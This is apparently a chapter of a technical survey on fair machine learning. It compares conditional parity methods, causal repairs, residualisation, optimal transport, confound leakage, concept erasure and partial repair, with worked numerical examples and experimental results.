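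### Conditional parity with many levels

Finer levels would help, but each then contains fewer people. Ghassemi and colleagues avoid fitting a separate repair in every level by training a single model on all the data, with a penalty for conditional differences. Their first method, FairLeap, uses the penalty

$$\sum_u q_u\,W_1\big(\nu_{0,u},\nu_{1,u}\big),$$

where ν₀,ᵤ and ν₁,ᵤ are the two groups' distributions of predictions at level u, and the weights q_u add up to 1. For the bank's decisions under parity, the penalty is 0.2 with any weights, while the ordinary parity gap is zero. The weights matter when the gaps vary. Equal weights give a level with ten people as much influence as a level with ten thousand, and weights in proportion to population favour the larger levels.

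The second method, FairBiT, matches men with women on both income and prediction. It gives a large weight to income differences within a match, and a person's prediction can't affect which income level they are matched to. This works as intended if men and women have the same distribution of incomes. In the bank example they don't, so at least half of the matches must cross income levels. As defined, the penalty then also counts differences in predictions between income levels, which the method is supposed to allow. FairLeap doesn't have this problem.

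Ghassemi and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets, averaging over ten runs. A method was on the frontier if no other was both fairer and more accurate. FairBiT reached the frontier on all four datasets when they measured fairness by the distance it minimises, and FairLeap with equal weights did so under its own measure. Being scored on its own measure partly explains each method's result, but both were also among the best under the other's measure.

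The comparison methods show why conditional parity is hard to achieve with simpler approaches. A model trained only on the accepted factor fully satisfied conditional parity but predicted poorly. Feldman and colleagues' feature repair predicted as well as an unconstrained model but failed to enforce conditional parity. This failure would be expected because the repair also changes the accepted factor, income, so people with the same repaired income can have different real incomes.

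### How transport can create an indirect effect

Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, object that we can infer little about what causes an outcome from equal distributions. They divide the dependence between S and an outcome into three parts. The direct effect is the influence of S on the outcome with everything else fixed. The indirect effect runs through things that S influences, such as the department someone applies to. The spurious part comes from causes that S and the outcome share.

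These parts can cancel out. In one of their examples, a company hires accountants by their scores on a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older candidates do better than younger ones, but women leave the profession earlier, so the female candidates are younger. The scores and job offers end up with the same distribution for both genders because a spurious effect of 14 percentage points cancels an indirect effect of the same size. This may be acceptable if women leave by choice and may not be if bad treatment drives them out, but the scores and offers look the same either way.

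Optimal transport can even add a new effect. In another of their hiring examples, applicants score either high or low on a test, and gender has no influence on the score. The company makes an offer to every man with a high score and every woman with a low score, and flips a coin for everyone else. Three-quarters of men and three-quarters of women get offers, so parity holds even though the company uses gender to decide.

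Suppose the company now transports the joint distribution of women's scores and offers onto men's. The numerical difference between a high and a low score is tiny, so it is cheapest to change scores and leave offers alone:

| Woman's score and offer | Share of women | New score |
|---|---|---|
| High, offer | 1/4 | High |
| High, no offer | 1/4 | Low |
| Low, offer | 1/2 | High or low, with equal probability |

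Men and women now have identical joint distributions: half have a high score and an offer, a quarter have a low score and an offer, and a quarter have a low score and no offer. To find the indirect effect, apply the men's decision rule to the women's new scores, and compare the share of offers with the 3/4 that men actually get. Give every woman a coin flip, whether or not the company needed it for the original decision. There are then four equally common cases:

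1. *Original score high, coin successful.* The woman got an offer, so her score stays high. The men's rule gives her an offer.
2. *Original score high, coin unsuccessful.* She got no offer, so her new score is low. With a low score and an unsuccessful coin, the men's rule gives her no offer.
3. *Original score low, coin successful.* The men's rule gives her an offer whatever her new score is.
4. *Original score low, coin unsuccessful.* She got an offer, so her new score is high half the time. The men's rule gives her an offer in that half.

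The total is 1/4 + 0 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8, so the indirect effect is 5/8 − 3/4 = −1/8. This effect was zero before the repair because gender had no influence on scores. The transport plan created it because whose score changed depended on offers. The new scores therefore contain information about the coin, which also affects the offers.

This is a fair objection to transporting features and outcomes together, but most of the repairs in earlier sections don't change the outcomes. Transporting only the scores would change nothing here, and a model trained on them without gender would give everyone a 3/4 chance. The remaining effect also appears only in the counterfactual comparison, so anyone who cares only about the distribution of scores and offers has nothing left to correct.

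Plečko and Bareinboim argue that the problem is widespread. They consider linear causal models with random coefficients, and for each one take the most accurate linear predictor with no average difference between the groups. They prove that its direct, indirect and spurious effects are almost never all zero. The theorem doesn't give the size of the remaining effects, and tiny ones might not matter in practice. In their tests on the COMPAS data, three standard fairness methods all substantially reduced the overall racial difference, but didn't necessarily bring the separate effects to zero.

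### Repairs built on causal assumptions

Plečko and Bareinboim propose transporting one set of variables at a time, in causal order. The analyst starts with the variables that share causes with S, continues with those that S influences, and ends with the outcome. At each step, the analyst compares people only with members of the other group who have corresponding values of the earlier variables. A set that counts as a business necessity keeps its dependence on S. In the hiring example, the scores stay as they are, and the offers change so that men and women with the same score have the same chance of an offer.

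This resembles Johndrow and Lum's chain, except that the causal order is fixed and the repair includes the outcome. The analyst has to sort the variables into the right sets and assume that no other hidden causes link them, but doesn't have to draw every arrow between them.

Salimi and colleagues' system, Capuchin, needs only a list of admissible attributes. It adds or deletes rows of the training data until the outcome is independent of the inadmissible attributes, given the admissible ones. Suppose a department admitted 20 of 40 men and 5 of 20 women, and department is the only admissible attribute. Deleting 10 rejected women, or adding 10 admitted ones, would raise the women's admission rate to the men's 50%. No individual record has to change, so the natural measure of distortion is the number of rows added or deleted.

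This guarantees that S influences predictions only through admissible attributes, provided that the list of these attributes is right and the classifier closely follows the distribution of its training data. On the Adult data, Capuchin's most flexible version removed almost half of the discrimination and lowered accuracy by 1%. *Data Management for Causal Algorithmic Fairness* (2019) reports that Capuchin had much the same effect on bias as dropping the sensitive and inadmissible columns, with much higher accuracy. It attributes the higher accuracy to enforcing independence only approximately, so some of the accuracy may come from the dependence that remains.

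Pirhadi, Moslemi and colleagues (2024), in *OTClean*, change values instead of adding or deleting rows. The user states a conditional independence, for instance that hiring decisions should not depend on hobbies or home town once qualifications are known. OTClean then looks for the nearest distribution that satisfies it, under a cost of movement that the user chooses. This is harder than ordinary transport. If H stands for hobbies, Y for the decision and Q for qualifications, the new distribution has to satisfy

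$$P(h,y,q)\,P(q)=P(h,q)\,P(y,q),$$

and both sides multiply unknown probabilities together, so a linear program no longer suffices. Pirhadi and colleagues use an approximate algorithm that alternates between two easier problems. It is guaranteed to converge, though not necessarily to the best solution. The output is a random rule for changing each record, so it can also clean records that arrive later. OTClean assumes that the stated independence is the right one but has no way to check this.

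Some attributes are hard to classify as admissible or inadmissible. Zheng, Jiang and Tan (2026), in *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space*, describe a lender in a town with one large factory that is about to close. A resident's ZIP code correlates with race, but it also predicts future hardship that current wealth doesn't reflect. Their method, LatentPre, adds a hidden variable for local economic conditions, estimates it from the other columns, and lets it influence the outcome while blocking the direct path from ZIP code to the outcome.

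LatentPre assumes that the causal graph is right and that the hidden variable is independent of race. The second assumption is doubtful in the factory example. If most of the factory's workers belong to one racial group, the closure affects that group most, so the economic conditions that matter to the lender are not independent of race.

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, define a prediction as counterfactually fair if changing a person's group would not change the prediction's distribution. In their example, a student's ability and gender both causally influence coursework, which influences the final grade. To construct the counterfactual, they infer the student's ability from coursework and gender, then draw new coursework from students of the other gender with the same ability.

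They prove that, in this model, counterfactual fairness is the same as demographic parity among people of equal ability. The best fair prediction is therefore the earlier formula for g*, applied within each level v of ability:

$$f_0^*(x,s)=\sum_t\pi_t\,F_{t,v}^{-1}\big(F_{s,v}(\eta(x,s))\big).$$

Ability is continuous, so Generali Lince and colleagues divide it into intervals. Wide intervals mix students of different ability, and narrow ones contain too few students. With the best width, their bounds on both unfairness and added error shrink roughly in proportion to the inverse cube root of the sample size, so halving them takes about eight times as much data.

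The formula also assumes that coursework and gender determine ability exactly, and that the analyst knows how. It further assumes that ability is independent of gender, so parity at every level of ability implies parity overall. This version of conditional parity is therefore stricter than demographic parity, and treats no difference between the groups' predictions as legitimate. Johndrow and Lum rule out legitimate differences in a similar way, by assuming equal average criminality.

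### Who decides what is justified

An obvious objection to all of these methods is that people disagree about which factors to accept. Ghassemi and colleagues leave the choice to the user, and that choice largely determines what the method requires. If the accepted set is empty, conditional independence is the same as full independence. If it contains every feature, any model that ignores S satisfies conditional parity, so deleting the S column is enough.

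Langbridge and colleagues accept education as a justified source of dependence, but a repair that accepted the diplomas in *Griggs* would have left their dependence on race in place. Criminal records raise the same problem. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who allows a risk model to use age, prior offences and the degree of the charge, but not gender or juvenile offences. If re-arrest is racially biased, though, so is a count of prior offences. Dwork and colleagues' alternative doesn't avoid the dispute either. They describe justifying the choice of distance as one of the most challenging parts of their framework, and expect the distance used in practice to be only society's best current approximation.

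Evidence can settle some disputes about which dependence is justified. An independent source can help show whether a factor means the same thing in each group. For example, surveys of drug use can show whether arrest records overstate one group's offending. Employers can also test whether a diploma matters for a job by comparing the later performance of workers with and without one. This is hard because an employer usually sees only the performance of people it hired.

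Plečko and Bareinboim show that statistical measures alone can't distinguish between causal mechanisms, even with unlimited data. Researchers can measure a direct effect by experiment, for instance by sending employers applications that are identical except for a male or female name. To find out why women leave accountancy early, they would have to follow the women's careers or ask them.

Experiments can't settle whether a university should compensate for unequal schooling that it didn't cause. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) notes that people often describe fairness as an essentially contested concept, and Johndrow and Lum leave the choice of criterion to policymakers and ethicists. An analyst can make the disagreement easier to judge by running the repair with several sets of accepted factors and publishing how many decisions change.

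## Which method removes more, and how far it moves the data

Linear removal moves the data less than optimal transport but also removes less of the dependence, whichever dependence an analyst chooses to remove. A short calculation gives the size of both differences when the groups are normally distributed, but real data requires experiments. In several experiments, models could still predict the removed variable from linearly repaired features, sometimes more easily than from the originals.

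### Two repairs of the same test scores

The table uses Feldman and colleagues' invented test scores from earlier, with normal distributions and as many women as men. It compares the two repairs for an employer with a cut-off of 600.

| | No repair | Residualisation | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women: mean, standard deviation | 550, 100 | 475, 100 | 475, 75 |
| Men: mean, standard deviation | 400, 50 | 475, 50 | 475, 75 |
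| Women above 600 | 30.9% | 10.6% | 4.8% |
| Men above 600 | 0.003% | 0.6% | 4.8% |
| Balanced error rate of the best guess at gender | 15% | 34% | 50% |
| Mean squared displacement | 0 | 5,625 | 6,250 |

Residualisation narrows the gap a lot, but women still pass 17 times as often as men. The disparate impact ratio is 0.06, far below the four-fifths benchmark. With a cut-off of 400 instead, men pass more often (93%, against 77% of women), so whoever sets the cut-off can choose which group benefits. Gender is also still fairly easy to guess from a residualised score. The best rule is to guess "man" for anyone within 68 points of 475 and "woman" for everyone else.

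Transport removes all of this but causes 11% more distortion. The root-mean-square movement rises from 75 points under residualisation to 79 under transport, while the average movement is 75 under both. Residualisation moves everybody by the same amount, whereas transport takes 125 points from a woman who scored 750 and only 25 from a woman who scored 350.

This comparison assumes that the analyst knows each person's gender. LEACE, which doesn't use it, would give everyone a score of 475, since there is only one feature. That also makes the scores independent of gender, but with a distortion of 11,875, almost twice that of transport.

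### Separating the means from the shapes

The extra 625 that transport costs in this example has a simple interpretation. Pair the members of group 0 with the members of group 1 in any way, and write m₀ and m₁ for the group means. The average squared distance between partners splits in two:

$$E\lVert X_0-X_1\rVert^2=\lVert m_0-m_1\rVert^2+E\big\lVert (X_0-m_0)-(X_1-m_1)\big\rVert^2.$$

There is no cross term because the centred values X₀ − m₀ and X₁ − m₁ average zero. The first part is the same for every pairing, so the cheapest pairing is the one that minimises the second part. If μ₀° and μ₁° are the group distributions after centring, the minimum distortion for full independence is therefore

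$$D=\pi_0\pi_1\lVert m_0-m_1\rVert^2+\pi_0\pi_1W_2^2(\mu_0^\circ,\mu_1^\circ).$$

The first term equals the distortion caused by residualisation. The second is the extra distortion caused by giving the groups the same shape. It is zero only if one group is already a shifted copy of the other, in which case the two methods coincide. Otherwise, transport moves the data further and removes the differences in shape that residualisation leaves in place. These results do not require normal distributions.

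Residualising the data and then transporting the residuals to their barycenter therefore gives the same result as transporting the original data directly. For the test scores, the distortion is 5,625 for the first step and 625 for the second.

For normal groups, the shape term has a formula. With one feature, a person z standard deviations above their group's mean has the value m₀ + σ₀z in group 0, and their counterpart has m₁ + σ₁z in group 1. Averaging the squared gap over a standard normal z gives

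$$W_2^2=(m_0-m_1)^2+(\sigma_0-\sigma_1)^2.$$

For the test scores this is 150² + 50² = 25,000, and a quarter of it is 6,250. With several features, covariance matrices Σ₀ and Σ₁ take the place of the standard deviations:

$$W_2^2=\lVert m_0-m_1\rVert^2+\operatorname{tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_0+\Sigma_1-2\big(\Sigma_0^{1/2}\Sigma_1\Sigma_0^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big),$$

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the features are uncorrelated in both groups, the second term is just the sum of the squared differences in standard deviation.

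Differences in correlation between groups also add to the distortion of a joint repair. The employer from earlier has two scores that are standard normal in both groups, with a correlation of 0.8 in one group and 0 in the other. Neither linear removal nor repairing each score separately would change these scores. The covariance term is 0.42, so with equal groups a joint repair has a distortion of at least 0.106.

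Even when the shape term is small, residualisation can leave a large disparity in who passes a selective employer's cut-off. If two equally large groups have means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, the mean squared displacement is only 1% larger under transport than under residualisation. Yet with a cut-off 2.5 points above the common mean, residualisation leaves pass rates of 0.6% and 1.2%, a ratio of 0.54. The extra distortion avoided by matching only the means is a poor guide to the remaining disparity, because squared displacement is averaged over everyone, while the disparity is concentrated in the tails.

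The analyst can also compromise by matching only the groups' means and covariances. For one feature, the analyst standardises each value within its group and then rescales it to a common mean and standard deviation. This requires estimating only means and variances, and if the groups are normally distributed, it is the optimal transport map. For other distributions, some dependence on the attribute remains. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) point out in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* that methods of this kind, which other researchers have applied to language models, are not guaranteed to stop a nonlinear model from recovering the attribute.

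### Removing one gene from forty-nine others

Janssen and colleagues made the fullest direct comparison of the two methods on real data in their work on feature importance. They used the activity of 50 genes in 571 breast-cancer patients. They treated each gene in turn as the protected attribute and repaired the other 49 with residualisation and, separately, with pairwise transport.

To measure how much each method had removed, they trained a random forest to predict the chosen gene from the other 49. They scored it by R², the share of the gene's variance it predicted in patients held out of training. Before repair, R² was above 0.2 for most genes and above 0.4 for many. After residualisation, the forests could still predict the chosen genes. After transport, R² was zero for all 50.

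Distortion was measured by the maximal information coefficient between each feature's old and new values. This measure of dependence runs from 0 to 1 and, unlike a correlation, also detects curved relationships.

| | Residualisation | Pairwise transport |
|---|---|---|
| Could a random forest still predict the removed gene? | Yes | No, for any of the 50 |
| Dependence between old and new values, typical | Near 1 | 0.6 to 0.9 |
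| Dependence between old and new values, lowest | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Janssen and colleagues conclude that transport's larger changes may have been necessary to remove the dependence completely. They add that residualisation's small changes are not much of an advantage, since it failed to remove the dependence.

The result is what the theory predicts for data with nonlinear dependence, but three details of the experiment make it less clear-cut. First, Janssen and colleagues residualised a gene only if its slope on the removed gene was statistically significant (p < 0.01). With 571 patients, this rule leaves a gene unchanged if its correlation with the removed gene is weaker than about 0.11. Many such genes can together explain much of the removed gene's variance, even though each explains almost none. For example, 49 genes that each had a correlation of 0.1 with the removed gene and none with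 each other would jointly explain 49% of its variance, all of it linearly. So some of what the forests recovered may have been linear dependence that full residualisation would have removed. The rule also makes the distortion look smaller, because unchanged genes match their originals perfectly.

The method also combined transport with linear regression. A gene's activity is continuous, so there are no groups to compare. Janssen and colleagues therefore sorted the 571 patients by the removed gene, cut them into about four bins of roughly 150, ran a linear regression within each bin, and transported the residuals. Part of the success may come from fitting a separate line in each bin instead of one line overall, which already captures a good deal of curvature.

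Finally, a score of zero for a random forest doesn't establish that the data are independent of the protected attribute. Pairwise transport doesn't control how the features vary together, and a forest trained on a few hundred patients could easily miss a weak pattern across 49 genes. Janssen and colleagues chose the pairwise version because chaining takes much more computation.

Transport removed more than residualisation, but it didn't produce better importance scores. In a test with 10 genes known to be linked to breast cancer and 40 genes shuffled at random, scores based on residualisation classified 98% of the genes correctly after 200 runs, compared with 82% for scores based on transport. After 5,000 runs, both classified every gene correctly.

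Neither method completely removed the dependence on the protected attribute in a second dataset, which describes the climate, soil, geology and vegetation of 643 river catchments in the United States. Its 29 variables depend on each other much more strongly than the genes do, and the other 28 can predict any one of them with an R² of at least 0.65. Janssen and colleagues suggest that transport would have done better with more accurate estimates of the conditional distributions. Bins of 30 catchments worked better than bins of 150, but 30 are very few for estimating the shape of a distribution.

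The catchment result is a warning for anyone removing a continuous attribute such as age or parental income. It is less relevant to race or gender, where the groups are given, so the analyst doesn't need bins. Neither dataset contained a legally protected attribute, so the experiment mainly shows how the methods perform under strong and curved dependence.

### When residualised features reveal more than the originals

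Medical researchers have long used residualisation, which they call confound regression. For example, a team that wants to diagnose a brain disease from scans may first regress every measurement on age, so that the model can't base its diagnosis on age. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) found in *Confound-leakage* that this regression can put information about the removed variable into the features.

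In their main experiments, they removed the outcome itself, Y. They regressed every feature on Y, kept the residuals, and trained a model to predict Y from them. Nobody would do this in practice, but it tests removal directly. If the residuals contain no information about Y, the model should do no better than chance. They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

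One dataset records which of a bank's customers subscribed to a term deposit. A small decision tree predicted this from the original features with an AUC of 0.75. After residualisation the AUC rose to 0.98, although the median correlation between the original and residualised features was 0.99.

Residualisation can produce such an increase even when the features contain no real signal. Hamdan and colleagues shuffled every column across customers, which destroys any real relationship with the outcome, and then residualised the shuffled columns. The AUC rose from 0.48 to 0.99. The shuffled columns had no real signal for noise removal to expose, so the information must have come from the residualisation.

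After the outcome was removed from ten benchmark datasets, decision trees predicted it better than before on eight of them, random forests and neural networks on seven each, and nonlinear support vector machines on five. Linear models predicted it less well, as expected.

The main cause is the one that made residualised home ownership reveal a person's group, and Hamdan and colleagues' results show that a very small shift is enough. Suppose prior arrests average 2.1 in group 0 and 2.0 in group 1, and the groups are equally large. Residualisation subtracts 0.05 from everyone in group 0 and adds 0.05 to everyone in group 1. A person with three arrests now has 2.95 or 3.05, depending on their group, so a decision tree can tell the groups apart perfectly, although the original counts revealed very little about group membership. The distortion is only 0.0025, so a small distortion doesn't mean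 the repair is harmless. Rounding the new values to whole numbers would hide the group again, but it would also restore the original counts and their covariance with S.

Hamdan and colleagues produced this effect in a simulation with a yes-or-no feature. Residualisation changed nothing when the feature was equally common in both classes, and the AUC was 0.50. After they swapped only two values in each part of the data, the AUC rose to 1.00. In a heart disease dataset, a decision tree that used two yes-or-no features from an electrocardiogram needed 117 nodes to reach an AUC of 0.74. After residualisation, a tree with 5 nodes reached 0.99.

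Residualising a rounded measurement can also leak the variable being removed. Hamdan and colleagues generated a normal feature and an unrelated continuous outcome, then residualised the feature on that outcome. The feature still did not predict the outcome. When they rounded the feature before residualising it, a decision tree predicted the outcome with an R² of 0.70. Many columns, such as age in years, are rounded.

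Continuous features can leak if their distributions aren't normal. If one group's values have two peaks and the other group's have one, equalising the means may put the single peak in the gap between the two, where a decision tree can easily isolate it. The leaks also add up across features. With 100 skewed features unrelated to the outcome, a random forest reached an R² of 0.23 after residualisation, but it did no better than chance with 100 normal features.

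Optimal transport is not automatically immune. For counts and categories, it would leak in the same way without Johndrow and Lum's random draws.

The leak matters most when S is related to Y, because a model trained to predict Y can then use S to improve its predictions. Hamdan and colleagues give a medical example with 126 people, half of whom had attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and 6,016 features of their speech. Depression often accompanies ADHD, and a diagnostic model shouldn't mistake one for the other. A random forest diagnosed ADHD with an AUC of 0.71 from the original features. After the team residualised the features on depression scores, the AUC rose to 0.91. With shuffled features it was still 0.84, so most of the apparent performance could have come from the depression score. A clinic that relied on the 0.91 would be using a model that partly diagnoses depression.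 If a lender removed race in the same way, the leak could bring race back into its predictions.

It is less clear how often this happens outside deliberately extreme tests. When Hamdan and colleagues replaced the outcome with simulated variables that correlated with it at 0.2 to 0.8, they saw signs of leakage in five of the ten datasets. *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* (2025) reports a mild case from ordinary research, in which removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions of cognitive test scores from many features of speech. The paper attributes the improvement to leakage, because all three variables were strongly related to the scores, but residualisation may also have removed some noise.

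An analyst can check for leakage by training a tree-based model to predict S from the residualised features and comparing it with one trained on the originals. Shuffling the features first, as Hamdan and colleagues do, helps to identify the cause, but it can miss leaks that depend on how a feature is distributed within each group. In one of their simulations, leakage raised R² from 0.29 to 0.42, but the shuffled version showed no increase. They know of no procedure that can rule out leakage entirely.

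### Neural networks against linear erasure

LEACE can't leak in this way, but a nonlinear model can sometimes still recover most of the original information. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a toy example with two groups of two points each in a plane. After LEACE, no straight line separates the groups, but a curve still does. The paper's proposed method maps the points of one group exactly onto those of the other, as transport would, so no model can distinguish the groups.

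A much larger test gives the same result. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used four image models to embed about 160,000 celebrity photographs. For each of 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, they erased one attribute with LEACE and treated predicting the other as the task for which the embeddings should remain useful. They then trained models to recover the erased attribute.

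| Model that guesses the erased attribute | AUC after LEACE |
|---|---|
| Linear, tested on the data used to fit LEACE | 0.50 |
| Linear, tested on new people | 0.54 to 0.55 |
| Neural network, tested on new people | 0.86 to 0.90 |

The first row shows the result that LEACE guarantees. The second is slightly above chance because the covariances come from a finite sample and don't exactly match those of new people. The third shows that the guarantee offers almost no protection against neural networks. Among people with the same task label, 92% to 97% of the guessers' original advantage over chance remained after the erasure. An auditor who checks only with a linear model would conclude that the attribute was gone.

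He, Li and colleagues also studied a more sensitive attribute. In their example, a hospital wants to share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can learn to detect a collapsed lung, without revealing whether a patient had a chest tube, which is part of their treatment history. The two are closely related, since 88% of the X-rays with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. LEACE lowered the AUC for guessing the tube from 0.93 to 0.80, and from 0.87 to 0.77 among patients with the same diagnosis.

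Residualisation did worse than no repair by this second measure. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUC was 0.07 to 0.14 higher on the residualised embeddings than on the original ones. Removing the overall gap between patients with and without a tube creates a new gap among patients with the same diagnosis, just as residualising the skill scores earlier created a gap between the two groups' graduates.

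Full independence can't solve this problem either. He, Li and colleagues prove that if the diagnosis and the tube are related, embeddings that are independent of the tube but still carry information about the diagnosis must reveal something about the tube to anyone who knows the diagnosis. Their variant of LEACE equalises the means within each diagnosis instead of overall. It still left the AUC among patients with the same diagnosis at 0.77, because it is also a linear method and the strongest guessers were nonlinear.

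Several newer methods are designed to stop nonlinear models from recovering the attribute. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes one that projects embeddings onto fewer dimensions, chosen so that the groups' densities match. Keeping fewer dimensions makes the attribute harder to recover, and in some settings the accuracy of nonlinear models falls almost to chance. Linear removal is still useful, because the method in its standard form struggled with strong linear signals, which also undermined the nonlinear erasure.

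Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, remove the attribute gradually and track how much useful information the embeddings lose. They find that embeddings from more capable models, which keep different concepts better separated, lose less of it. If this holds generally, the argument that nonlinear erasure must ruin an embedding may weaken as models improve.

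Simai and colleagues train two neural networks together. An encoder turns each embedding into a code, with a penalty for any dependence between the code and S, and a decoder learns to rebuild the embedding from the code and S. If the code is exactly independent of S and the decoder makes no errors, the code contains everything in the embedding except S. The proof assumes that the rest of the information is already independent of S, which is rarely true when S is race or gender. The proof also doesn't show that training will reach this ideal, so it doesn't refute Belrose and colleagues' conjecture that no tractable method can protect against every nonlinear model.

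Simai and colleagues measure this method's distortion by how accurately the decoder can rebuild the original embedding. Mean squared displacement can't be used because the code's coordinates don't correspond to the embedding's. Residualisation would get a perfect score on their measure, because anyone who knows S can reverse it.

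## Partial repair and its effects on individuals

Full repair can change people's records a lot, so analysts often repair the data only partially. In each method, a setting λ controls the amount of repair, from 0 (no change) to 1 (full repair). For some data, setting λ to one half leaves the protected attribute as easy to guess as before, or makes it easier. The choice of method also affects which individuals gain or lose, and whether two people with the same record end up with the same values.

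### Blending, geometric repair and random repair

Partial linear removal takes a weighted average of the original and residualised features, (1 − λ)X + λX̃. Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover does this, with α in place of λ. The result keeps a fraction 1 − λ of the original covariance with S, and its distortion is λ² times that of full residualisation. By the same argument as for full removal, this is the smallest distortion possible for that much remaining covariance. With group means of 4 and 5, λ = ½ moves everyone by a quarter of a point and leaves a gap of half a point between the means.

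Feldman and colleagues apply the same idea to transport and call it geometric repair. Each person travels a fraction λ of the way from their original value to their fully repaired value T_S(X):

$$\tilde X_\lambda=(1-\lambda)X+\lambda\,T_S(X).$$

*Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* uses the same path for distributions of predictions. Moving them 1 − √α of the way to the barycenter leaves a share α of the original squared Wasserstein distance, so moving them halfway leaves a quarter of it.

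Random repair, which del Barrio and colleagues proposed as an alternative, tosses a biased coin B for each person. With probability λ the person gets the full repair, and otherwise their record stays as it was:

$$\tilde X_\lambda=B\,T_S(X)+(1-B)X,\qquad P(B=1)=\lambda.$$

For the same λ, geometric and random repair move people the same distance on average. But the mean squared displacement is λ²D under geometric repair and λD under random repair, where D is the distortion of full repair. It is larger under random repair because that method moves fewer people farther, and squaring gives long moves more weight.

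### When the groups move closer but stay distinguishable

Del Barrio and colleagues object to geometric repair because it can bring the groups much closer together without making S any harder to guess. In their example, one group's feature is uniform between K and K + 1, and the other's is uniform between −K − 1 and −K. If the groups are equally large, the barycenter is uniform between −½ and ½. Geometric repair shrinks the distance between the group centres from 2K + 1 to (1 − λ)(2K + 1). Since each group is one unit wide, they don't overlap until that distance falls below 1:

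$$d_{TV}=\min\big(1,\,(1-\lambda)(2K+1)\big).$$

S therefore stays perfectly predictable until λ exceeds 2K/(2K + 1). For K = 10, that is 20/21, or about 0.95. By then everyone has moved 10 units without S becoming any harder to predict, so the entire drop in predictability comes from the last half-unit of movement.

Random repair turns each group's distribution into a mixture of the barycenter, with weight λ, and the group's original distribution, with weight 1 − λ. The barycenter part is the same in both groups and cancels, so the total variation distance between the groups is exactly 1 − λ times the original distance. It therefore can't exceed 1 − λ, the bound that del Barrio and colleagues give. The table compares the two methods for K = 10.

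| λ | Average movement | Mean squared movement, geometric | Mean squared movement, random | Lowest balanced error rate, geometric | Lowest balanced error rate, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.25 | 27.6 | 55.1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 9.45 | 89.3 | 99.2 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.98 | 10.29 | 105.9 | 108.0 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 10.5 | 110.3 | 110.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Movement and predictability can change by different amounts because Wasserstein distance, which measures movement, depends on how far apart two matched people are, while total variation, which measures predictability, depends only on whether their values differ. Geometric repair brings each matched pair closer together, but the two values still differ until λ reaches 1. Blending residualised features has the same weakness, and in this example it gives the same figures as geometric repair because the groups differ only by a shift.

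With whole-number features, partial repair can make the protected attribute easier to predict than it was before. Suppose counts of prior arrests are spread evenly over the whole numbers 0 to 9 in group 0 and 1 to 10 in group 1. The best guess at S from these counts has a balanced error rate of 0.45. Full transport moves a count of k in group 0 and its counterpart k + 1 in group 1 to k + ½, which makes the groups indistinguishable. But geometric repair with λ = ½ moves them to k + ¼ and k + ¾, so everyone's group can be read from the fractional part. Random repair with λ = ½ raises the balanced error rate to 0.475.

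These examples favour random repair, but geometric repair can be better for groups that already overlap. If a feature is normally distributed in both groups, with means of 4 and 5 and a standard deviation of 1, either method with λ = ½ raises the best guesser's error rate from 31% to about 40%. Geometric repair requires half the mean squared movement, 0.0625 against 0.125.

Random repair also gives weak protection in selective decisions. In the K = 10 example with λ = 0.9, an employer who accepts everyone above 0 takes 55% of one group and 45% of the other, which just meets the four-fifths benchmark. An employer with a cut-off of 5 takes only the 10% of the first group whose records were, by chance, not repaired, and nobody from the second.

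*Optimisation Strategies for Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024) limits the remaining dependence directly. The analyst sets a tolerance for each value the repaired features can take, and tolerances of zero give full repair. The tolerances bound the total variation distance, but the bound also depends on the number of values, so small tolerances can add up.

### Results on real data

Del Barrio and colleagues also compared geometric and random repair when they tested for gender disparities in 2,500 records from the Adult dataset. They looked for the λ at which the 95% confidence interval for the disparate impact ratio reached 0.8. For random repair, they averaged 100 runs.

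| Model | Error without repair | λ and error, random repair | λ and error, geometric repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20.6% | 0.3, 20.7% | 0.55, 21.4% |
| Random forest | 16.8% | 0.5, 19.3% | 0.5, 20.8% |

Random repair did better with both models, but the difference for logistic regression was only about 17 people out of 2,500. For the random forest, geometric repair brought the ratio closer to parity at higher values of λ. The target was also lenient. Judging by how del Barrio and colleagues describe the unrepaired data, the target applied to the upper end of the interval, so the estimated ratio was still below 0.8.

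Feldman and colleagues tested geometric repair on the Adult data, German credit data and the exam results of 118 firefighters seeking promotion, increasing λ in steps of 0.1. All three datasets failed the four-fifths rule before repair and passed it after enough repair. On some partly repaired data, though, the ratio of selection rates rose above 1, so the classifier favoured the minority. An analyst therefore has to measure the ratio for the classifier they will use, rather than choose λ by formula and expect a particular ratio.

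Feldman and colleagues also tested a "combinatorial" repair, which moves each person's value through the values of people who hold the same rank in other groups. It performed much like geometric repair, but it can reverse the order of two people in the same group.

### Who overtakes whom

For a single continuous feature, full residualisation and full transport keep the order of people within each group, as do blending and geometric repair at any λ. Wang and colleagues prove the same for their three ways of limiting the gap between two groups' predictions.

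If the groups start with different distributions, repair has to change how some people rank against members of the other group. In Feldman and colleagues' test scores, women's scores are higher on average and more spread out. A woman with 600 starts 150 points ahead of a man with 450. Residualisation gives them both 525, while transport gives her 512.5 and him 550. Under geometric repair, he overtakes her once λ exceeds 0.8.

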